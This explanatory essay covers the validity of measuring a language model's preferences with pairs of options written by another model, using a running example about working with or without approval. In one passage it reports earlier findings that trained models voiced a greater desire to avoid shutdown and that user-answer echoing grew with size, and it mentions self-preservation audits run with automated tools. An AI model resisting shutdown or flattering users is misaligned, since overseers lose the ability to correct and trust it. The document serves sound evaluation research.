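# Measuring a language model's preferences with contrasting items written by another model: when the results are valid

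## How pairs of model-written options are used to measure preferences

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. Language models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and when a task leaves room for choice, their choices follow patterns. A model may tend to take creative jobs over repetitive ones, or to act at once where another model would ask first. Researchers call a stable tendency to choose one kind of thing over another a preference, without claiming that the model feels anything. Preferences matter partly for practical reasons, because a model may avoid tasks that go against its preferences or work less hard on them, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*. To measure a preference, researchers commonly offer the model two options, ask it to pick one,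 and repeat this over many pairs. Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write them.

Take a researcher who wants to know whether a model prefers work that it may finish without approval. One model, the writing model, produces two task descriptions:

- "Plan the event budget and make the final cuts yourself"
- "Plan the event budget and send the proposed cuts for approval"

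Both versions of the task have the same event, budget and planning. They should differ only in who makes the final decision on the cuts, and this intended difference is the target attribute. Two texts like these, which should differ in only one respect, form a minimal pair. The pair and a question, such as "Which of these tasks would you rather do?", make up an item. The researcher gives the item to the target model, whose preferences are being measured, and records the answer. Other items involve a catering contract, a software release or a hiring round, each with a version to finish alone and a version to send for approval. If the target model picks the version to finish alone in 75% of trials, the researcher concludes that it prefers to work without approval.

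The researcher infers the preference from the observed 75%. This inference holds only if nothing else about the two texts, or about how the researcher presented them, affected the choice.

### From grammar to dispositions

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. A linguist pairs an acceptable sentence ("The keys are on the table") with one made unacceptable by a single change ("The keys is on the table"). Speakers accept the first and reject the second, and the change explains why because the sentences are otherwise identical. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced this method for systematically testing language models in 2018. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Two years later, Warstadt and colleagues scaled this up in BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000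 English pairs.

The same logic works outside grammar. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses pairs of everyday situations that differ in one fact. For example, changing a couch to a lamp removes the unstated constraint that the object is too heavy to carry. The target model chooses between two actions, and the researchers check whether its choice changes with the fact.

A test of preferences goes a step further than the linguists' tests by showing the model both halves of the pair and asking it to choose between them. Faulty items are also harder to detect. Any fluent speaker can confirm which of two sentences is grammatical, so linguists can usually spot a badly built item when speakers disagree with its label. But nobody can say which way a model ought to choose between making the cuts and sending them for approval, so the result from a faulty pair looks just like a finding.

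### Letting a model write the test

Having models write tests of behaviour goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), which first circulated in December 2022. Researchers had previously paid crowdworkers to write such tests, which was slow and expensive, or used existing data where there was any. Perez and colleagues tried several procedures that took different amounts of human effort. The simplest was to instruct a model to write yes/no questions. The most elaborate used several stages of generation and filtering by models to produce Winogender schemas, which are sentences in which only the gender of a pronoun changes. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, in some cases more often than they did for comparable human-written datasets.

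The result was 154 datasets. Among the models of the time, larger ones more often repeated back a user's preferred answer. More training on human ratings made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

Those models are long out of date, but researchers still generate examples, filter them and then have people check them. The agreement figure shows that people and the writing model mostly gave the same label to an example. It is little evidence of whether two longer options match in length, tone and polish, a problem that hardly arises when the options are "yes" and "no". Other researchers have since re-examined the datasets.

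Some newer prompts are designed to make the two options match more closely. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses one that requires two contrasting answers, each under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), differing only in the words needed to turn the concept into its opposite. The writing model may not follow such instructions.

Automation now covers the whole test as well as the writing of questions. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic released *Bloom*, an open-source tool that starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour. A model expands the description into an account of what to look for, then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next, a model runs each scenario with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of conversations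 that score 7 or more.

There is decent evidence that Bloom's scores measure something real. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. In nine cases out of ten, Bloom also distinguished a model instructed to show an odd trait from the same model without those instructions. But Bloom mostly measures how often a behaviour appears in open conversation, not how a model chooses between matched options. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that it cannot guarantee that two test cases differ by exactly one word, and a minimal pair needs that sort of control.

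Anthropic has since built Bloom into the third version of Petri, its tool for broader audits, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user chooses which models write the scenarios, run the conversation, answer and judge, and can choose the same model for more than one role. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini both to write the scenarios for a self-preservation audit and to converse with the target model. The researchers requested 40 scenarios and got 36 valid ones.

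The published work closest to the event-budget example is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic generated families of tasks that vary along one dimension, such as difficulty or stakes, while holding other characteristics constant. It then measured how often the model preferred each task to a fixed set of reference tasks, and how fast that rate rose or fell along the dimension. Two of the dimensions concern freedom of action: "outcome agency", the ability to make choices that affect the final output, and "method agency", a say in how to do the work when the output is fixed. Mythos 5.1 showed a strong preference for outcome agency and a slight one for method agency. The card's account of these tests describes the tasks as generated but does not identify what wrote them.

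### From choices to a score

Models, like people filling in questionnaires, can show position bias, a tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of its content. The standard precaution is to present each pair in both orders equally often.

Suppose the target model is given the event-budget pair 40 times, 20 times in each order. It picks "make the final cuts yourself" in 18 of the 20 trials where that option comes first, and in 12 of the 20 where it comes second. The choice rate is the share of all trials in which it picks the option with the target attribute, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

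For anything beyond a simple count, analysts convert rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking an option divided by the chance of not picking it. A rate of 0.5 becomes 0, a rate of 0.75 becomes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and a rate of 0.25 becomes −1.10. On this scale, analysts can add the effects of separate influences on a choice, so they can give position its own term.

The usual model for this is the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets out. Write each strength as the exponential of a number β, add a term α for whichever option comes first, and the chance that option i, shown first, beats option j is

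P(i over j) = σ(βi − βj + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The order term is also old. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses it with an allowance for ties and credits it to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

With one pair and two orders, the preference and the position bias are simple to calculate. Here i is the "yourself" option. When it comes first, its rate of 0.9 gives log-odds of 2.20, which equals βi − βj + α. When it comes second, its rate of 0.6 gives log-odds of 0.41, which equals βi − βj − α. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference, 1.30, and half their difference is the position bias, 0.90. A preference of 1.30 corresponds to a choice rate of 0.79 with no position effect. This is slightly above the raw average of 0.75 because position bias pulls the average of the two raw rates towards 0.5.

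At the extreme it drags the average all the way. Here is the same calculation for three imaginary target models:

| Target model | Picks "yourself" when first | Picks "yourself" when second | Choice rate | βi − βj | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards finishing alone | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Indifferent | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the first option | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 | grows without limit |

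The model in the bottom row could have answered without reading the options. It scores (20 + 0)/40 = 0.50, the same as a model that compared them and had no preference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) compare such a model to a student who marks the first answer on every paper. An examiner who swaps the order of the answers on half the papers will record the student's judgement as balanced.

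On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials in one order and all 20 in the other, which averages to 0.50, the same score an indifferent model would get. Won and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of items on which the model is "locked", meaning that its majority answer is the same letter in both orders. An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of items by chance. Opus was locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas, which is hard to attribute to chance, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18. DeepSeek's share fell to 22% when the researchers accessed it in a way that let it reason before answering, so the locking came from the test conditions at least as much as from the model.

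A single α for the whole test would also have described Opus badly, because its answers on the other seven dilemmas depended on the content of the options. In a test with lettered options, each letter always appears in the same position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) separates letter from position by giving the options random identifiers, and also varies the wording of the prompt.

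For a single contrast, the choice rate is enough, with the two orders reported separately. The Bradley–Terry model is useful when many options are compared with one another. Wang and colleagues gave each of 20 models 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions, and required the model to answer the question it picked so that the choice had a consequence. They fitted a β to each question with a term for position, then multiplied by 400/ln 10 to get Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. On this scale, the 1.30 above is 226 points. For six of the 20 models, the position term alone was 200 points or more, enough to give one of two equally attractive questions a 76% chance of being picked because of its position.

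All this assumes that a model's choices follow a single ranking from least to most attractive, but they may not. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues for more than one ranking.

### Scoring by probability instead

The linguists' method scores the options without asking the model to choose between them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-probability. The researcher computes this for each option and treats the one with the higher log-probability as preferred. Each option can be scored separately, which avoids position bias.

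Comparing log-probabilities makes sense for grammar, since an ungrammatical sentence should be less predictable than its grammatical twin. It is mostly the wrong measure for preferences, because a model may find a description of a task very predictable without being disposed to choose the task. Length also affects the score. Every added token can only lower the total, and "send the proposed cuts for approval" makes its option one word longer than the other. Corrections for length and word frequency exist, but they can change the results of minimal-pair tests, as *BLiMP-RO* (2026) notes.

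Researchers can also ask the usual question and read the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B". This is still a forced choice with the same position bias, and its only advantage is that it avoids repeated sampling. It also requires access to the probabilities, which is not available for some models. The model's choices are therefore the better basis for measuring preference, provided that researchers record them for both orders of the options.

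Correcting for order, however, doesn't remove other differences between the options. In Wang and colleagues' test, nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure" questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. A pipeline of language models had written those 20 questions, working backwards from what models produce when free to write anything. People on the website Quora had written the other 180. The leisure questions therefore differed from the rest in authorship as well as subject, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features merely correlated with their labels could be driving the preferences they found. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to the event-budget pair, in which one option is shorter and addresses the model directly as "yourself". If the target model picks that option three times in four, the score could reflect its length or wording rather than a preference for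 working without approval.

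## Stating which preference is measured and what would count as evidence

Even if length and wording don't affect the choice, a choice rate of 0.75 for "make the final cuts yourself" fits several preferences. The target model may prefer to make the final decision on the budget, to avoid waiting for people, or to do less work, since sending the cuts to someone is an extra step. A researcher who has written down only "preference for autonomy" cannot tell which of these the items should measure and which would confound the result.

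In the same model, Anthropic's score for outcome agency was strong and its score for method agency was slight. A single score labelled "autonomy" would have hidden that difference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises test builders to define precisely what they measure, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately. For the event-budget test, the definition might read: when offered two versions of a task that involve the same work, the model tends to choose the one in which it makes the final decision without a person's approval. This excludes a preference for short tasks and a reluctance to write to people. The original pair does not fully fit this definition because its two versions do not involve quite the same work.

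Psychologists use the word "construct" for a property, such as a preference, that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the test score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what this requires, and their answers differ on what someone must show to claim that a model prefers something.

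### What makes a score a measure of something

Researchers faced this problem early in personality testing, because they had no outside standard to check the tests against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that the researcher write down a network of expected relations linking the construct to behaviour and to other constructs, then test its predictions. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, anxiety is the better interpretation.

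For a preference to work without approval, the network might contain these predictions:

- The choice rate stays well above one half when the approval option is the shorter one.
- It falls towards one half when the approver may only acknowledge the cuts and cannot change them.
- In real tasks where asking is optional, high-scoring models ask for approval less often than low-scoring ones.
- The score has little relation to a general liking for short tasks.

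A failed prediction can have several causes. Suppose the target model scores 0.75 on the items but asks for approval every time it is given a real budget. The items may have measured a preference for brevity instead. The preference may not hold when the stakes are real, which would mean the nomological network was wrong. Or the instructions for the budget task may have told the model to ask, in which case the experiment did not test the preference. Cronbach and Meehl allow the researcher to revise the interpretation of the items, the network or the experiment, but a revised interpretation needs new data before anyone should rely on it.

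Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose a researcher tests many models, and their autonomy scores correlate 0.40 with a separate measure of how much each model favours short tasks. If autonomy is defined as independent of favouring short tasks, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with autonomy. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with how often each model finishes real work without asking, autonomy would account for between 36% (0.60 squared) and 84% of that variation. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the real work might have something irrelevant in common. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

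Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the interpretation of test scores and any action based on them, not of the test itself. The same score of 0.75 could therefore support the claim that a model picks these options without supporting the claim that it will skip approval steps in a company's accounts department.

Messick described two ways that interpreting test scores can go wrong. A test may cover too little of the construct it is meant to measure, as when every item concerns an event budget. Or its scores may also reflect something outside the construct, as when a mathematics test contains passages that poor readers cannot follow. Minimal pairs can easily have the first fault while avoiding the second, because the simplest way to keep two options closely matched is to reuse a few templates, which cover little of the construct.

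Messick wanted evidence beyond correlations, about whether the items cover the construct, whether people (here, models) reach their answers by the expected process, whether the scoring suits the construct, whether results hold across tasks and settings, and whether scores relate to other behaviour as predicted. He also counted the consequences of using the test as evidence. If a company withholds permissions from a model because the wording of the items inflated its score, the harm counts against the validity of that use. If the score was accurate, withholding permissions is a policy question. Messick required a convincing argument that the available evidence is enough, but he did not require every kind of evidence.

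*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For the event-budget test, this means that the preference must exist before the model is asked the question, and that a stronger preference must cause a higher choice rate. A correlation between the two is not enough, just as the correlation between adults' height and weight does not make a bathroom scale a valid measure of height.

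The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same test. Suppose that some developers train their models to be brisk, which makes those models both prefer short options and hesitate to ask for approval. If "yourself" is always the shorter option in a test, the scores would predict real behaviour quite well even if length alone determined every choice. A researcher following Cronbach and Meehl might accept the test until someone checked for length. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the test would never have been valid. Messick would reject the interpretation of the scores, though someone who only wanted to predict which models skip approval might still find them useful.

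Borsboom and colleagues seem to describe better what a researcher wants to know, and Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, have since defended a similar causal view against current testing guidelines. But the definition doesn't include a way to find out whether a test meets it. Cronbach and Meehl's list of methods is still more useful for that, especially their advice to change the attribute by experiment and see whether the score changes with it. This is easier with language models than with people. A researcher can instruct or train a model to favour working without approval and then run the test again, much as Gupta and colleagues gave models odd traits to check Bloom's scores. An unchanged score counts against the test, while a changed score shows that the test can register such a preference, though not what produced the original 0.75.

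### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher needs more of this evidence to support a stronger conclusion. A result of 0.75 can lead to three different claims, and reports often make the strongest when their evidence supports only the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the "yourself" option on these items | Choice rates in both orders, repeated trials, a margin of error | The lead vanishes when the researcher repeats the test |
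| It would do so on any fair items of the kind, whoever wrote them | A description of the kind, a varied sample of tasks and wordings, several writers including people, checks on other differences between the options | The rate falls to about one half on items from another writer |
| It has a disposition that also shows outside the test | Predictions about other behaviour, fixed in advance, and evidence against rival explanations | The model asks for approval as often as models with low scores |

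The weakest claim reports only how a particular version of the model responded to particular texts and a particular question. It doesn't assume a construct, such as an underlying preference, so most of the dispute about validity doesn't apply to it. But most readers take a sentence like "the model prefers autonomy" to mean more than this.

In the middle claim, "fair" means that no difference other than the target attribute favours either option. The researcher also needs to specify what "of the kind" covers. Cronbach and Meehl describe defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Running the event-budget pair 10,000 times could give a very small margin of error, but it would strengthen only the claim about that pair. Adding pairs about catering contracts and software releases extends the result to more tasks, but if the same model wrote them all, the researcher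 still doesn't know whether the result depends on how that model writes.

Evidence for a disposition outside the test has to come from behaviour that looks different from the test. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about varied behaviour than to predictions about very similar behaviour, so a second set of forced choices adds little. A better check would give the model a spreadsheet, a real spending limit and an optional button for requesting approval. If the model's behaviour there didn't match its stated choices, that would not refute the middle claim, since a model may choose consistently between descriptions of tasks and still act differently when doing them. Each preference needs its own test of whether stated choices carry over into action.

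### Whether there is a preference to find

All of this assumes that the target model has a preference. One can object that it has none, and that its answer depends on how the question is put. Some evidence supports this objection, such as Claude Opus 4.8 favoring one answer letter on many of the dilemmas. Kearns (2025) also notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, citing several earlier studies, that rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically shift a model's results. If such small changes can make a model get a sum wrong, they could presumably also change its choice on a question with no right answer.

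A disposition requires less than the objection implies. Glass is fragile before anyone drops it, even though it breaks only when dropped. Similarly, a model is disposed to choose work without approval if it tends to choose that way across a range of questions. Cronbach and Meehl accepted constructs this minimal, which could be little more than a summary of observed behaviour and a prediction that unobserved cases will follow the same pattern. The objection then becomes a prediction that the model's choices will show no consistent tendency as the questions vary, which a researcher can check.

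A preference should stay the same under variations that don't affect the choice itself, such as reordering the options, relabeling them, or asking "Which would you rather do?" instead of "Which should I assign to you?". It can change when the stakes do. A model that signs a catering contract without approval but seeks approval for a hiring decision may have a stable preference that depends on the stakes, and the researcher should narrow the definition of the preference to reflect that.

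Such narrowing can go too far, because a researcher who redefines the construct after every surprise can find a preference in any pattern. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an intelligence test with seven parts, only four of which, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with each other. The test's developer concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but then finds that a block puzzle with mimed instructions also correlates with those four, and has to revise the definition. A researcher has to test each new definition on new data and, if the failures continue, drop the claim to measure the construct.

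A model's choices can also be stable without reflecting a preference about approval. If the option to finish alone contains the word "yourself" in every item, a model that simply favours that word will choose as consistently as one with a preference about approval. The questions must therefore vary in wording as well as subject.

It is harder to say whether the reply would satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, who require an attribute that exists and has effects. A model's learned parameters exist before the question is asked, and when two models reliably answer the same question differently under the same settings, something in the models must be responsible. But this could be a single tendency at work in every item or several separate habits, one about budgets and another about contracts, that happen to affect the scores in the same direction. Separate habits would be enough to predict choices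 on new items of the same kind. They would be a weaker basis for saying that one attribute caused the scores, and they give less reason to expect the same behaviour in a new kind of task.

### How AI benchmarks fare

Most published work on the validity of AI tests is about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test ability or safety, but the problems found in them are still a fair guide to the problems preference tests are likely to have.

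Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. They used keywords, a screening model and then 29 expert reviewers to narrow these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the articles. Reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between these percentages mean little, but the 16.0% figure is low enough that this doesn't matter.

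A definition and a justification are still only words on a page. Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to estimate validity from the scores themselves. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to explain many scores by a few hidden properties:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one language model's scores on p benchmarks, f lists its levels on a smaller number k of hidden capabilities, and e is error. The table L, with p rows and k columns, shows how strongly each benchmark is linked to each capability. Two benchmarks that measure mathematical reasoning should both have strong links to that capability, and a history quiz should have a weaker one.

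The hidden properties inferred from language models' scores tend to be stand-ins for the models' size. Kearns describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and size explained a quarter of the variance in that factor. In a smaller analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, the factor that explained the most variance correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this model fitted better than the ordinary factor model on measures that account for simplicity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an alternative method that treats capabilities as a direct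 summary of the scores.

In the same equation, let x be a model's log-odds of picking the "yourself" option on each item, and let f contain its preference for working without approval and its taste for short text. If the "yourself" option is shorter by the same amount in every item, and every item offers the same degree of independence, the two columns of L are proportional. No analysis of those scores can then separate the two influences, so the researcher needs new items in which the approval option is shorter.

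In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether benchmarks that share a label agree with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably because of answer formatting. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Their design adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several properties with several ways of measuring each.

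Benchmarks of ability agreed well with each other, but a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks agreed less well, and correlations among those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built, since "bias" may cover several properties that have no reason to go together. That is a fair interpretation, but someone using a single "bias" score still can't tell which of those properties it measures. "Autonomy" could easily cover several unrelated properties too.

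For preference tests, the most important finding from Desai and colleagues is that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a model, predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Two forced-choice tests of autonomy might therefore agree largely because they share a format. These correlations are across models, so they help show what separates one model from another, but they cannot by themselves show why a particular model chose "yourself" in three trials out of four. To find that out, the researcher has to vary the items or alter the model.

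A benchmark score can reflect something other than the trait it is named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question in which John and Maria often go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. The same check can also support a benchmark's label. Scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with other tests of over-refusal than with tests of any ability that Desai and colleagues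 tried. For the event-budget items, the equivalent check would be whether, across models, the autonomy score correlates more strongly with how often a model goes ahead when approval is optional or with a liking for short tasks.

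## Writing two options that differ in one respect

Linguists trust minimal pairs for reasons that only partly carry over to tests of preference.

### Why the linguists' pairs work

A language model gives every string of words some probability, including ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, trace that probability to two hidden causes. One is the message m that a writer wants to express. The other is g, which is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error. Summed over all messages and both values of g, the probability of a string s is

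P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The last factor is how likely people are to express that message at all, and it can outweigh grammar. People write about some "he" far more often than about a Cordelia, so the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" can be more probable than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself". If the first message is 1,000 times as likely as the second and an error makes a string 100 times less likely, the ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable. People also seldom write about more than one moon, and Hu and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

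Pairing a grammatical sentence s with an ungrammatical sentence s′ that differs by one error removes the effect of their shared message's probability, P(m). Suppose that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors are rare. Nearly all the probability of s then comes from its own message, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). The ungrammatical s′ most likely comes from a writer who meant the same message and made an error, so log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A. Here ε is the chance of an error, and A covers the number of possible errors and the likelihood of neighbouring messages. Hu and colleagues treat A as constant. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels log P(m) and leaves −log ε − log A.

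Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

- The two sentences in a pair should have correlated log-probabilities, because they share a message, and the correlation should weaken as their meanings drift apart. Both held in both languages.
- The gap in log-probability within a pair should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did. In English the correlation weakened for loosely matched pairs, as predicted, but the much smaller Chinese set showed no clear sign of this.
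- Without pairing, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. On pooled English sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. When the same models compared sentences within pairs, they were right about 80% of the time.

The third prediction answers critics who had argued that if probability reflects grammar, a single cut-off should divide grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But a model with little grammar would also separate them poorly, so the argument depends on the result within pairs. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides some further support. It found that classifiers trained on a model's internal states predict grammaticality better than log-probability does, and correlate only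 moderately with log-probability.

### A preference pair has to change the message

Both event-budget options are grammatical, but they differ in meaning, as they must for a model to prefer one task over the other. Applying the same subtraction to them cancels the error term, which the linguists wanted to measure. It leaves only the message term, log P(m₁) − log P(m₂), which the linguists had arranged to cancel.

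For two task descriptions, that remainder includes differences in both meaning and phrasing, because Hu and colleagues count a choice of wording as part of the message. In their scheme, "gave presents to the children" and "gave the children presents" are two messages. A researcher can match the phrasing in length, sentence structure, tone and so on, but the meanings must differ, and one will usually describe a more ordinary state of affairs.

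Tests of social bias had this problem earlier. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences that differ in the demographic group they mention, so that researchers could compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two. People who checked a sample accepted 80% of the items, against 62% for a rival dataset, StereoSet. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that some of the stereotypical sentences may read as more fluent, and a model that favours fluent sentences would look biased for that reason alone.

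Scoring the event-budget pair by log-probability has the same weakness. The shared opening, "Plan the event budget and", contributes equally to both options, so only the endings affect which one scores higher. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that log-probabilities are a more reliable measure of how plausible a sentence's meaning is than asking the model directly. Scoring by log-probability therefore favours the approval option if planners in the model's training text usually send their cuts to someone for approval.

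There is a standard correction, which *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposed for multiple-choice questions. It compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability after a neutral lead-in. With invented log-probabilities for the two endings, it works like this:

| Ending | After "The task I would rather do is" | After "The task is" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| make the final cuts yourself | −14.0 | −15.0 | +1.0 |
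| send the proposed cuts for approval | −11.0 | −11.5 | +0.5 |

The raw score in the first column is 3.0 higher for approval, making it about 20 times as probable, but the gain is 0.5 higher for "yourself". *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses a related design, scoring the same text in two contexts so that the text's own plausibility cancels out. A preference test could use the contexts "The task I would rather do is" and "The task I would rather avoid is".

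The corrected score is better than the raw one, but it still measures how strongly a phrase about wanting is associated with a phrase about approval. A model could have learned that association from other people's complaints about their managers. Probability also spreads over different wordings of the same thing, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* warns. "Make the final cuts yourself" shares probability with "decide on the cuts alone" and "have the last word on cuts", so an option with many common paraphrases gets too low a score.

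### What forced choice removes and what it leaves

A forced choice puts both options in the prompt, so the result depends little on how likely the model would be to write either one itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) made this argument for ordinary questions, where scoring the text of an answer mixes how likely it is as an answer with how likely its wording is.

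In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested the idea directly with 282 handmade pairs of sentences that differ in which word is stressed. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and some larger ones did much better with a forced choice. Models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which could have distorted the probabilities. Pasternak therefore replaced the usual marks of stress with random strings of symbols, which are even stranger. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell further for probabilities. Forced choice was significantly more accurate than probabilities in five combinations of model and prompt with the usual marks, and in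 twelve with the random strings. Odd style therefore distorts forced choice less, at least in models that are good enough to make the comparison.

The choice of method can reverse a finding. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured how compressing small models to save memory affects them. On one set of 2,000 questions, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose by 9.8 points after compression when they scored the text of the answers, but fell by 13.6 points when they asked for a letter. When they averaged the letter results over two answer orders, accuracy still fell by 7.3 points. Across the models and question sets, the two methods' estimates of the effect correlated at only 0.10, whereas measurement noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77. All eight models had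 fewer than two billion parameters, and models that small often handle lettered questions badly, so the disagreement may be milder in large ones. Still, a preference that appears under one method may not appear under the other.

Forced choice does not remove the effect of the message's plausibility. Organisations normally want someone to approve a budget, so a target model asked "Which of these tasks would you rather do?" may pick the approval option because it looks like the more normal instruction, or like the answer a sensible employee would give. This counts as a preference under a definition that asks only for a stable disposition, but it is a preference for ordinary arrangements rather than for approval itself, and the two predict different behaviour. A model that prefers ordinary arrangements would seek approval for a budget but not for the font of a memo.

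The remedy is to include both tasks where people normally get approval, such as signing a lease, and tasks where asking would be odd, such as choosing a font. If the target model leans towards working without approval in both groups, the ordinariness of that option can't explain the result. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies the same logic to grammar by training classifiers on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a classifier relying on probability would fail on new sentences.

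Researchers can also check the items for bias by changing the question. Pasternak ran every item a second time without the background, so that neither sentence was the right one. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, which showed that the items were biased, but the bias was too small to explain the main result. Preference items have no background to remove, but the researcher can show the model the same pair, ask "Which of these is the more usual instruction?" and see whether the answers follow the same pattern as the preferences.

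### How much freedom to give the writing model

How well the form of two options matches depends largely on how much of the text the writing model supplies. Here is the event-budget contrast at three levels of freedom:

| The writing model supplies | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | Task: plan the event budget. Final decision: yours. | Task: plan the event budget. Final decision: the manager's. |
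| The task and one clause | Plan the event budget and send the cuts to the manager for information. | Plan the event budget and send the cuts to the manager for approval. |
| Both texts | You'll own the budget for our summer event from start to finish, and the call on what to cut is yours. | Put together a budget for the summer event, then check in with Dana before anything gets cut. |
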